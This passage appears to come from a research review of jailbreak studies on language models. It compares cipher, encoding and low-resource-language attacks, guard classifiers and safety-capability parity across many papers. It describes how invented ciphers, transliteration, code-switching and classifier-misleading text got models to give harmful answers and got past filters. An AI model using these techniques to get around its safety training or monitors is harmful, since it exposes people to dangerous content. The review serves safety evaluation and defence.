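*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to gpt-oss-20b, using three techniques for framing a request, none of which is an encoding. The reported attack success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three. The paper presents this as proof that defences against individual techniques do not extend to combinations, but it tested only one of the three alone. Two techniques together also reached 71.4%, so adding the third did not raise the rate.

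The percentages are doubtful too. The paper defines its rate as the share of 70 prompts that drew harmful replies, with ten prompts from each of seven harm categories. But every figure in its comparison matches a whole number of categories, such as one in seven or, for 71.4%, five in seven. If the paper counted a category as a success after any harmful reply, the share of harmful replies could be much lower than 71.4%. The older Claude results are better evidence that combinations matter, because Wei and colleagues also tested each part separately on the same requests.

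### Invented ciphers and reasoning in 2026

GPT-4 could not use a scrambled alphabet in 2023, but newer models can learn one from the prompt. Huang and colleagues exploited this in a 2024 attack called bijection learning. In September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* reported similar attacks on more recent models. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five, though with little detail and often without finishing. GPT-5.5 did so in one of five, and usually replied in the cipher that it could not help. On a different request, GPT-5.5 complied every time when the cipher was combined with a known technique that escalates over several messages.

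Five attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model complies. A model that complies 60% of the time would comply all five times in about 1 of 13 such tests.

Models refused when the cipher changed only a few letters and complied once it changed more. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* attributes this to task difficulty, in line with the threshold it proposes, but that threshold may partly reflect when the cipher hides the most dangerous word in the request. In the paper's tests, the standard cipher began to hide that word at about the point where Claude Sonnet 4 always complied, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with a much easier cipher chosen to hide it. Varying the difficulty while keeping the word hidden would test whether difficulty has its own effect.

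The attack worked only with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the models first translated the request into English, and the attack no longer got past their safety training. Mismatched generalization and overload both predict this result, so it does not favor either explanation. Users cannot switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The paper predicts that this model and later Claude models will mostly resist the attack, but it includes no tests of them.

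Reasoning did not always protect earlier models. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one to six stacked ciphers. Reasoning appeared to help against a single cipher, but with two or more, the attack success rate was higher with reasoning than without. The rate with reasoning peaked above 65% at three ciphers. Reasoning may have raised u by helping the model decode the request, without lowering s enough to compensate. The attack success rate against GPT-5 also rose slightly, from 0% with one cipher to at most 8% with two.

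The oldest encodings now work much less well as jailbreaks, though some models are still vulnerable. Neither Base64 nor ROT13 succeeded against GPT-5 in 50 attempts each. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested smaller open models and found that Base64 had limited success against two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with about a fifth of their replies passing the paper's threshold for harmfulness. None of the models it tested could decode ROT13, so the cipher's failure against them can't be attributed to safety training.

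### Filters around the model

A commercial chat service may also use classifiers to block harmful exchanges, so its replies do not depend on the model alone. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's classifier from inside the company. They applied each of 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to 25 harmful biology requests. They sent the resulting prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and had the classifier score each exchange.

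Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless science questions by about a third. The most successful attack left the question itself unchanged instead of enciphering it, and used an automated search to find text that misled the classifier. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. For these rates, Zhu and colleagues counted any exchange that the classifier let through, whether or not the answer was unsafe.

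The results suggest that classifiers block many ciphers, which qualifies the claim in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* that enciphered text gets past them because it looks like gibberish. The paper's successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5 involved explosives, while Zhu and colleagues tested a biology classifier, so the attack may have worked because no classifier was screening for explosives.

### What outsiders have to infer

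Testing a finished model can show that it answered a request in one form and refused it in another, but attributing the difference to safety training requires knowing what that training contained. Like Wei and colleagues, Handa and colleagues didn't have that information when they concluded from GPT-4o's low attack success rate on Base64 that OpenAI had trained it on encoded requests. They inferred the training from the low rate, so the low rate cannot also confirm that the training caused it.

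GPT-5 may resist these attacks because OpenAI trained it to refuse requests in many ciphers, because its reasoning translates them into English, or because its safety training generalizes better than GPT-4o's did. Its refusals in the two ciphers that Handa and colleagues describe as new seem to support the last two explanations. But both ciphers were in print by October 2024, the year before GPT-5 appeared, so OpenAI could have added them to its training data.

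Developers can also change a service between tests. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* found that by June 2026 its attack was getting shorter and less detailed answers from Gemini 3 Flash than before, although the model name had not changed. Google had received two reports of the attack in May and had not replied, so the paper could not establish whether Google had retrained the model, added a filter or changed something unrelated.

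## Tests of deployed models in low-resource languages

Anyone can translate a harmful request with a free online service, so languages that safety training did not cover are easy to exploit. Millions of people also write in these languages and may receive harmful answers without trying to get them.

### Translated requests to GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful English instructions, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and labelled them by hand using Wei and colleagues' scheme. The last column below gives s, the unsafe share of clear outcomes, calculated from their figures.

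| Language | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% | 7% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% | 14% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% | 49% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% | 47% |

GPT-4 answered five of the 520 requests in English and more than half of them in Zulu. The attack success rate was nearly three times as high in Scots Gaelic as in Guarani because GPT-4 gave far more clear replies in Scots Gaelic, but s was almost the same in both. By s, GPT-4 was weakest in Hmong, where it refused only 24 requests and answered 150.

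GPT-4 often named the language of the request or translated the request into English instead of answering it. It also misread some requests, for example taking "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a play. Shen and colleagues later called this tendency to give irrelevant replies in low-resource languages the relevance curse, and the tendency to give harmful answers more often the harmfulness curse. The relevance curse lowers the attack success rate by lowering u, the share of clear outcomes, while the harmfulness curse raises it by raising s.

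The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests for which the attack succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The same calculation gives 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so the gap remains large when the attacker gets the same number of attempts.

Yong and colleagues also tried the Base64 attack from Wei and colleagues, which worked on one of 520 requests. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it, but any such protection did not extend to Zulu.

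*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, used native speakers instead of machine translation to translate the requests. Its test set, MultiJail, has 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The paper classed languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and as low-resource if they made up less than 0.1%. GPT-4 judged the replies after Google had translated them into English.

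| Unsafe replies | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 3.4 times as high in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and GPT-4's was 2.8 times as high, which the paper summarizes as "about three times". Much of ChatGPT's gap comes from Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28.3%. Its rate in the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged 8.3%, below its rate in medium-resource languages.

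Both papers tested the same version of GPT-4 and reported similar results for Bengali, 13.3% and 12.7%. The far higher rates that Yong and colleagues found in their low-resource group are therefore probably due more to the choice of languages than to the requests or the translators.

### Plain requests in ten languages

In later tests, the gap depended heavily on the model. *S-Eval* (2024) reported that models were less safe overall in languages with fewer resources, but that three closed commercial models were more consistent across languages than open ones.

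The widest comparison is *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, from November 2025. It covers six models and ten languages, using AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the unsafe rates for plain HarmBench requests in seven of the languages:

| Model | English | German | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
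| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 2.5% | 2% | 5% | 1.5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 3% | 5.5% | 6% | 8% | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 14% | 13.5% | 28% | 38% | 33% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 13.5% | 19% | 46.5% | 54% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 17% | 15.5% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 17% | 47.5% |

All four open models were much less safe in Telugu than in English. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers was between 3% and 8% in all ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 12 unsafe answers in English and three in Bengali. Those counts are too small to show that English is less safe, but they give no evidence that it is safer. On AdvBench, neither commercial model's rate of unsafe answers exceeded 1.6% in any language, while Qwen2.5 14B's was 0% in English and 44.8% in Swahili.

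The commercial models probably understood the requests, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their low unsafe rates. On a translated test of general knowledge, GPT-4o scored 73% in Swahili and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 75%. Qwen2.5 7B scored 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its modest unsafe rate on HarmBench in Swahili may be partly because it didn't understand the requests. Invalid replies would lower the paper's HarmBench rates, which appear to be calculated over all 200 requests because they are all multiples of 0.5%. The judge's Swahili labels are also the least certain, because the researchers had not found a Swahili speaker to check them.

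Other tests of commercial models agree that plain translation had become a weak attack. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, sent harmful requests in Welsh and Tamil to six models, three times each, and counted any harmful engagement as a success. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted every request in both languages, although attacks in English worked 3% and 2% of the time. The other models varied:

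| Attack success rate | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |

The reported standard errors imply about 50 requests in each of Welsh and Tamil. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so the Gemini models may have been no safer in these languages than in English. The scoring also gives zero to both refusals and failures to understand, and Broomfield and colleagues found that models properly understood only 45% of the written instructions in Welsh and Tamil.

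*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using 47 MultiJail requests that had passed a strict check on translation quality. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language clearly affected the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies, but its effect on the harmful rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Every model did have its lowest harmful rate in English, and with so few requests the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

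Marx and Dunaiski contrast their low rates with an 83.49% harmful rate they cite for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023. This comparison overstates the improvement because the 83.49% figure must come from Deng and colleagues' tests with an added jailbreak instruction. Deng and colleagues' averages imply that ChatGPT's harmful rate for plain requests in Swahili was at most 16.5%.

### Translation combined with jailbreak prompts

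*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* also combined each language with two known attacks. One rewrites the request as a formal logic formula, and the other wraps it in a reusable template that its inventors had optimized against GPT-4o. The table gives unsafe rates on the HarmBench requests.

| Model | Logic, English | Logic, Swahili | Logic, Telugu | Template, English | Template, Swahili | Template, Telugu |
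|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 29.5% | 6% | 0% | 47.5% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 62% | 54.5% | 15% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.5% | 58% | 27% | 47.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 42% | 40% | 94.5% | 81% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 99.5% | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 12% | 19% | 99% | 72.5% | 58% |

The paper ranks the languages by safety for each model and averages the ranks. English is the safest for plain requests and the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu is the third least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. The paper suggests that models are better at interpreting unusual prompts in languages they know well, but are not equally well trained to refuse those prompts.

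A strong attack can push s close to 1 in every language, and the attack success rate then depends on whether the model can follow the prompt and write a relevant answer. Models do that best in English. The logic attack raised the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5 7B from 11.5% to 80% in English but lowered it from 17% to 12% in Swahili, most likely because the model could not interpret a logical formula with Swahili terms. This explanation remains an inference without separate figures for invalid replies.

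The reversal does not hold for every model. With the template, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were safer in English than in Swahili and Telugu. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, compared with 30.5% in German, 44% in Turkish and 45% in Chinese. In the paper's example, it refused an English request to explain how to disable a rental scooter's tracker but gave steps in Turkish. German and Chinese are high-resource languages, so the gap is between English and other languages generally. It also shows that a model can refuse plain requests equally well in every language and still be easier to jailbreak outside English.

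Small differences in the unsafe rate under the logic attack mean little, because the rate depends heavily on word choice. When the researchers replaced the terms in the formulas with synonyms, it changed by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5 7B in English and by 30 for GPT-4o in Telugu.

These open models are therefore less safe in rare languages when given plain requests, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are not. Under jailbreak prompts, the ranking of languages by safety depends on the model and the attack. For example, GPT-4o was most vulnerable in Bengali with the template, at 82%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate in Bengali was 13%.

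The paper also tested a defensive prompt that tells the model to check its answer before returning it. The prompt cut the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5 14B on plain requests from 35.5% to 21.5% in Telugu, but raised it from 2% to 8% in English. Across models, the languages that were less safe without the prompt generally stayed less safe with it.

Deng and colleagues had earlier added an English role-play jailbreak to their translated requests. With it, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28.3% in English and averaged 40.7% in the other nine languages. Translation still made the attack stronger, but the unsafe rate no longer rose clearly as language resources fell. They suggest that the malicious instruction dominates the model's decision.

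*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, September 2026) found the opposite effect. The study used a structural attack, which changes how a request is laid out, and required the model to answer in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. On HarmBench requests, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 90% in English, 83% in Spanish, 73% in Hindi and 69% in Arabic. Across two models and two sets of requests, the attack succeeded more often in English in 11 of 12 comparisons.

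Addagada attributes the decline mainly to the relevance curse, because the judge counted only specific, usable answers as successes. The pilot was small, with 30 requests per condition, and its 12 comparisons are not independent because they share only four English baselines. On the second set of requests, about financial crime, Gemini 2.5 Flash often replied in English despite the instruction, so those replies are weak evidence of its safety in the requested language.

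These results conflict less than they seem to, because Deng and colleagues translated the request, whereas Addagada changed only the language of the answer and left the rest in English. The structural attack also succeeded 80% to 100% of the time in English, so another language could add little. Neither Hindi nor Arabic is a truly low-resource language, so the study does not rule out a stronger combined effect in a language such as Zulu.

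### West African languages, mixed languages and changed scripts

One recent benchmark appears to contradict the low rates for commercial models. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests per language and reported these approximate refusal rates:

| English | Yoruba | Igbo | Hausa | Igala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 50% | 40% | 35% |

The English requests are blunt, while the others ask for the same kind of help framed as role play, historical research or folklore. Some of the gap with English could come from this framing, which is itself a jailbreak technique. Faruna wrote the non-English requests natively to reflect how speakers might phrase them, and states that language matters more than framing, but gives no results for the same framings in English.

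The scoring may also be unreliable, because a program looked for English refusal phrases and could count a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. It also treated any reply under 20 words as a probable refusal, so it could count short compliant replies as refusals. One reply out of 14 changes a rate by about seven percentage points, so neighbouring languages in the table may differ by only one reply.

Faruna also proposes a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, defined as 1 − R/E, where R is the refusal rate in the language and E is the rate in English. For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The same mismatch occurs for the other three languages. Despite its name, the measure uses only refusal rates, not the model's internal state.

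Attackers need not translate a whole request. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested four ways of changing 385 AdvBench requests, using 18 languages and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the multilingual Aya Expanse 8B. Besides ordinary translation, they tried:

- code-switching, which translates only the harmful phrase and leaves the rest in English;
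- transliteration, which writes the translated request in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters;
- translationese, in which a program translates the request into the language, back into English and into the language again.

With ordinary translation, the reported attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Success rates for code-switching varied less with language resources, but still reached 82% with Yoruba and 85% with Zulu. Transliteration results differed most between languages, from 99% with Korean and Hindi on Llama 3.1 8B to nearly zero with French and several low-resource languages already written in Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to transliteration depends more on the script than on the amount of training data.

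The rates are probably too high, because the study counted a reply as a success whenever its classifier did not label it a refusal. A separate filter removed replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but fluent, irrelevant replies passed. The study reported a rate of 96% for Qwen2.5 7B in Swahili. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* found 36% for the same model and language, also with AdvBench requests, but its judge counted a reply as a success only if it contained harmful content. Different translations may explain part of the gap, but the different definitions of success probably explain much of it.

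The same problem affects the comparison between techniques. If a model can't read the one phrase that code-switching translates, the rest of the prompt is a mostly harmless English sentence with nothing to trigger a refusal. A model that can't read Korean in Latin letters may also reply with something irrelevant. Either reply would count as a jailbreak, so the 99% figure could reflect an inability to read the text more than a failure of safety training.

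Some of the transliteration figures are also inconsistent. For Qwen2.5 7B, Ifebi and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Yoruba, 38 percentage points below English, which implies an English rate of 38%. But they also report that Russian is 48 points below the same English baseline.

### Tests by governments and developers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) announced a joint test of two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, North America and Australia translated or checked more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma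 2 27B but did not reveal which results belong to which model. People reviewed the automated judge's verdicts.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but every language scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The shortfall also appeared in Chinese and Japanese, so it was not confined to languages with little training data. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about eight points for one model and 14 for the other.

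Jailbreaking prompts had the lowest scores. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. This fits the finding that a model can handle plain requests similarly across languages but respond differently to jailbreaks. The two models' Swahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points, which suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language.

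A reply was acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so nonsense could make a language look less safe in this test. In most other tests, nonsense lowers the attack success rate. Reviewers saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili, and added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases. Most results come from one run per language, and some languages were tested on only part of the prompt set.

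The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and where it does, it covers only a few high-resource languages. This is a rare general statement from the industry, and it supports the premise of mismatched generalization, although the document gives no figures and names no models. The Forum also says that nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the classifiers around them or both, and it recommends testing each separately.

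### Irrelevant answers, poor translations and weak judges

In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French, so its errors were not limited to low-resource languages. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such replies, which makes a model look safer than it is.

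A judge can also err in the other direction by failing to recognize a refusal. Vij and colleagues report that models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where they would seem impolite. A method that searches for stock refusal phrases could count a polite redirection as compliance. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating a judge separately for each language and reporting results by language, because a single average hides both kinds of error.

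Translation can also make a model look safer or less safe. Marx and Dunaiski sent the models machine-translated conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. The harmful rate averaged 72.7% in English but only 49.1% in Zulu and 45.7% in Xhosa, where the models also produced more irrelevant text. Read alone, these figures would suggest better safety in Zulu and Xhosa. The researchers instead blame poor translation, and asked native speakers to correct the opening messages and continue the conversations themselves:

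| Harmful conversations | Machine translation | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski take the increases in Zulu and Xhosa as confirmation that poor translation had held the attacks back. But the rate rose even more in English, which needed no translation. Most of the increase may have come from the speakers' ability to adapt their messages to each reply, since the automated test followed a fixed script. A better test would have native speakers translate the fixed script and change nothing else.

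In *Minionese*, extra rounds of machine translation raised the attack success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, the rate rose from 15% with ordinary translation to 48% with the extra rounds. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the altered phrasing makes it harder for the model to detect harm. The translations may also have lost some of the harmful meaning, in which case answering them would not be a safety failure. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a translated benchmark called CompositeHarm and found that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact, while others become distorted or disappear.

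Even an accurate translation may not preserve what makes a request harmful. In the joint test, reviewers judged the Cantonese replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was a request for help with infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the copyright had already expired under Canadian law, so helping would not have been wrong.

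## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models

If mismatched generalization explains encoded jailbreaks, some of them should work on a strong model and fail on a weaker one that cannot read the request. Several studies compare models in ways that test this prediction. The comparison is most useful when it separates u, the share of requests with a clear outcome, from s, the share of those requests that the model answered unsafely.

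### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4

Wei and colleagues ran the same attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The full Base64 attack got 11 unsafe answers from GPT-4 but only one from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the outcomes for this and three other ways of disguising the 32 requests, along with the values of u and s calculated from those outcomes.

| Disguise | Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unclear | u | s |
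|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 2 | 29 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Base64 | GPT-4 | 11 | 21 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| ROT13 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 6 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ROT13 | GPT-4 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Vowels removed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 18 | 11 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Vowels removed | GPT-4 | 5 | 26 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Sensitive words split up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 17 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
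| Sensitive words split up | GPT-4 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

On Base64, u rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 1.00 for GPT-4, while s stayed about the same. GPT-4 gave more unsafe answers because it understood more requests, and there is no sign that it refused a smaller share of those it understood. But GPT-3.5's s is based on only three clear replies, one of them unsafe, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 91%. The ROT13 figures are also based on few clear replies, eight from GPT-3.5 and 12 from GPT-4.

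GPT-3.5 failed to answer the harmless control question in Base64 and in ROT13, while GPT-4 answered it in both. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-3.5 refused 17 of the 32 harmful requests, but it also failed the control in that form, so it was probably declining messages it could not read.

The attack that removes vowels gives a more reliable comparison, because both models answered the control and each gave at least 21 clear replies. Again, u rose and s barely changed.

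Splitting sensitive words into pieces produced a different result. Wei and colleagues say that GPT-3.5 resisted this attack because it could not understand complex inputs, but it answered the control and refused 17 of the harmful requests. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, u rose by about 15% and s more than tripled, so most of the increase in unsafe answers came from GPT-4 refusing less often. A stronger model can therefore be worse at refusing disguised requests, as well as better at reading them.

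At least one attack worked for each of the 32 requests on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 was not the safer model overall. Role play in plain English worked better on GPT-3.5, the weaker model. One popular prompt got unsafe answers to 97% of requests from GPT-3.5 and 75% from GPT-4, and another got them to 66% from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4. Both models could read these prompts, so greater capability could not raise the attack success rate by raising u. The three attacks that combined Base64 with other techniques worked better on GPT-4. They got unsafe answers from it on 56% to 94% of requests, while at least 97% of GPT-3.5's replies were unclear.

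*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found a similar split when it asked models to reply in a Caesar cipher. The attack succeeded almost twice as often with the cipher as without it among requests that the models understood, but the cipher made no notable difference across all requests. Together, these results imply that the cipher roughly halved the share of requests that the models understood. The paper predicted that the attack would become more dangerous as models got better at ciphers.

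### A cipher of adjustable difficulty

A model either can or can't read a fixed encoding such as Base64, so comparisons using fixed encodings tend to show sudden jumps. In bijection learning, Huang and colleagues used invented ciphers whose difficulty they could adjust. Their main setting, dispersion, is the number of letters the cipher replaces, from 0 (plain English) to 26. Replacing letters with numbers rather than other letters makes the cipher harder still.

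Researchers varied the number of letters the cipher changed, called its dispersion, on two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and sorted the failed attacks by cause. When the cipher changed few letters, the models understood the requests and often refused them. As it changed more, refusals fell to zero, but the models increasingly repeated the request back or wrote nonsense. The attack worked best when the cipher changed an intermediate number of letters.

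In the formula, a harder cipher raises s and lowers u. The attack success rate peaks where a slightly harder cipher would raise s by the same proportion as it lowers u. A stronger model can still write sensibly in ciphers where a weaker one produces nonsense, so its u is higher at each difficulty. If its s is no lower, its peak must be at least as high as the weaker model's. The prediction that stronger models are more vulnerable therefore depends on them not getting better at refusing ciphered requests as they get better at reading them.

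Huang and colleagues tested several model families on 35 HarmBench requests, with six tries per request. In the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, the attack's peak success rate was higher on the stronger model. The stronger model also scored higher on a general-knowledge test in the cipher that worked best against it, so its harmful answers were probably more competent. Google's Gemini models were an exception, because the attack kept working better on them as the cipher got easier. This suggests that refusals never became common enough to outweigh the models' better understanding of the cipher.

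Their larger tests, on 320 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, support the trend less well. A request counted as answered if any of several randomly generated ciphers worked. The last column shows how often at least one of 11 older encodings and ciphers worked, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code.

| Model | Invented ciphers, HarmBench | Invented ciphers, AdvBench | Older encodings, HarmBench |
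|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 92% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 94% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 94% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 88% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 66% | 28.1% |

GPT-4o was less vulnerable to the invented ciphers than GPT-4o mini on both sets of requests, and Claude 3 Opus was less vulnerable than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on HarmBench. The tests used ciphers of the same difficulty for both GPT-4o models, and harder ones might have worked better against the larger model. Still, the evidence that peak vulnerability rises with model strength comes from 35 requests, so one request changes the attack success rate by almost three percentage points. Stronger models clearly remained vulnerable, but the evidence that they were more vulnerable than weaker ones is modest.

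The attack's 86.3% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was measured with up to 20 tries per request, whereas each of the 11 older encodings had one. Repeated tries more than doubled the attack's success rate on every model, so its single-try rate on Sonnet must have been below 43.2%. Some of the gap between 86.3% and 20.9% therefore comes from the extra tries.

The older encodings became less effective with each successive Claude model in the table, but the invented ciphers did not. Anthropic may have extended safety training to well-known encodings, which would not necessarily help with ciphers invented later. By contrast, the older encodings worked nearly twice as often on the larger GPT-4o model as on the smaller one.

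Huang and colleagues found some ciphers that were too hard for any model of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned that future models might learn them. The attack in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* works on some newer models when they answer without reasoning, but it produced only gibberish on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5.

### A test of safety-capability parity

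Huang and colleagues used the same attack to test whether a guard needs to be as capable as the model it protects, in this case Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One guard checked the conversation before Sonnet replied, and another checked the reply. Both were general chat models instructed to detect unsafe content, and both saw the whole conversation, including the explanation of the cipher. Without guards, the attack worked on 73.8% of HarmBench requests within six tries.

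| Model used as guard | Effect on attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to nearly zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

Of the weaker guards, GPT-4o mini missed most attacks and still blocked some harmless messages. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all attacks, but only by blocking almost everything written in the cipher. These results fit Wei and colleagues' claim that a guard cannot properly protect a model more capable than itself.

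The Sonnet guard was as capable as the model it protected, and Huang and colleagues were surprised that it helped so little. It blocked none of the 100 harmless requests, but a guard that lets most requests through would also score well on that test. Equal capability was therefore not enough. A guard also has to apply its judgment to enciphered text, and a copy of the target model may have the same weakness there.

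The drop of 10 points somewhat understates the Sonnet guard's effect, because the attacker needed only one success in six tries. If tries were independent and equally likely to work, the guard would have cut each try's success rate from about 20% to 16%, stopping roughly a fifth of the successful ones. This is still poor protection for a system that calls Sonnet three times instead of once. The test is also weak evidence about guards that developers have trained on enciphered text, because the guards tested had only a prompt.

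### Reading and refusing in newer models

Newer models keep getting better at working in ciphers. Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude models lost on five sets of multiple-choice science questions when each question was put inside one of 28 jailbreaks, most of them based on ciphers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

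When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, with the maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7%. Most jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly in Claude Sonnet 4 and stronger models, whereas the loss from complex ciphers shrank more gradually as models got stronger. One reason, seen in transcripts, is that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

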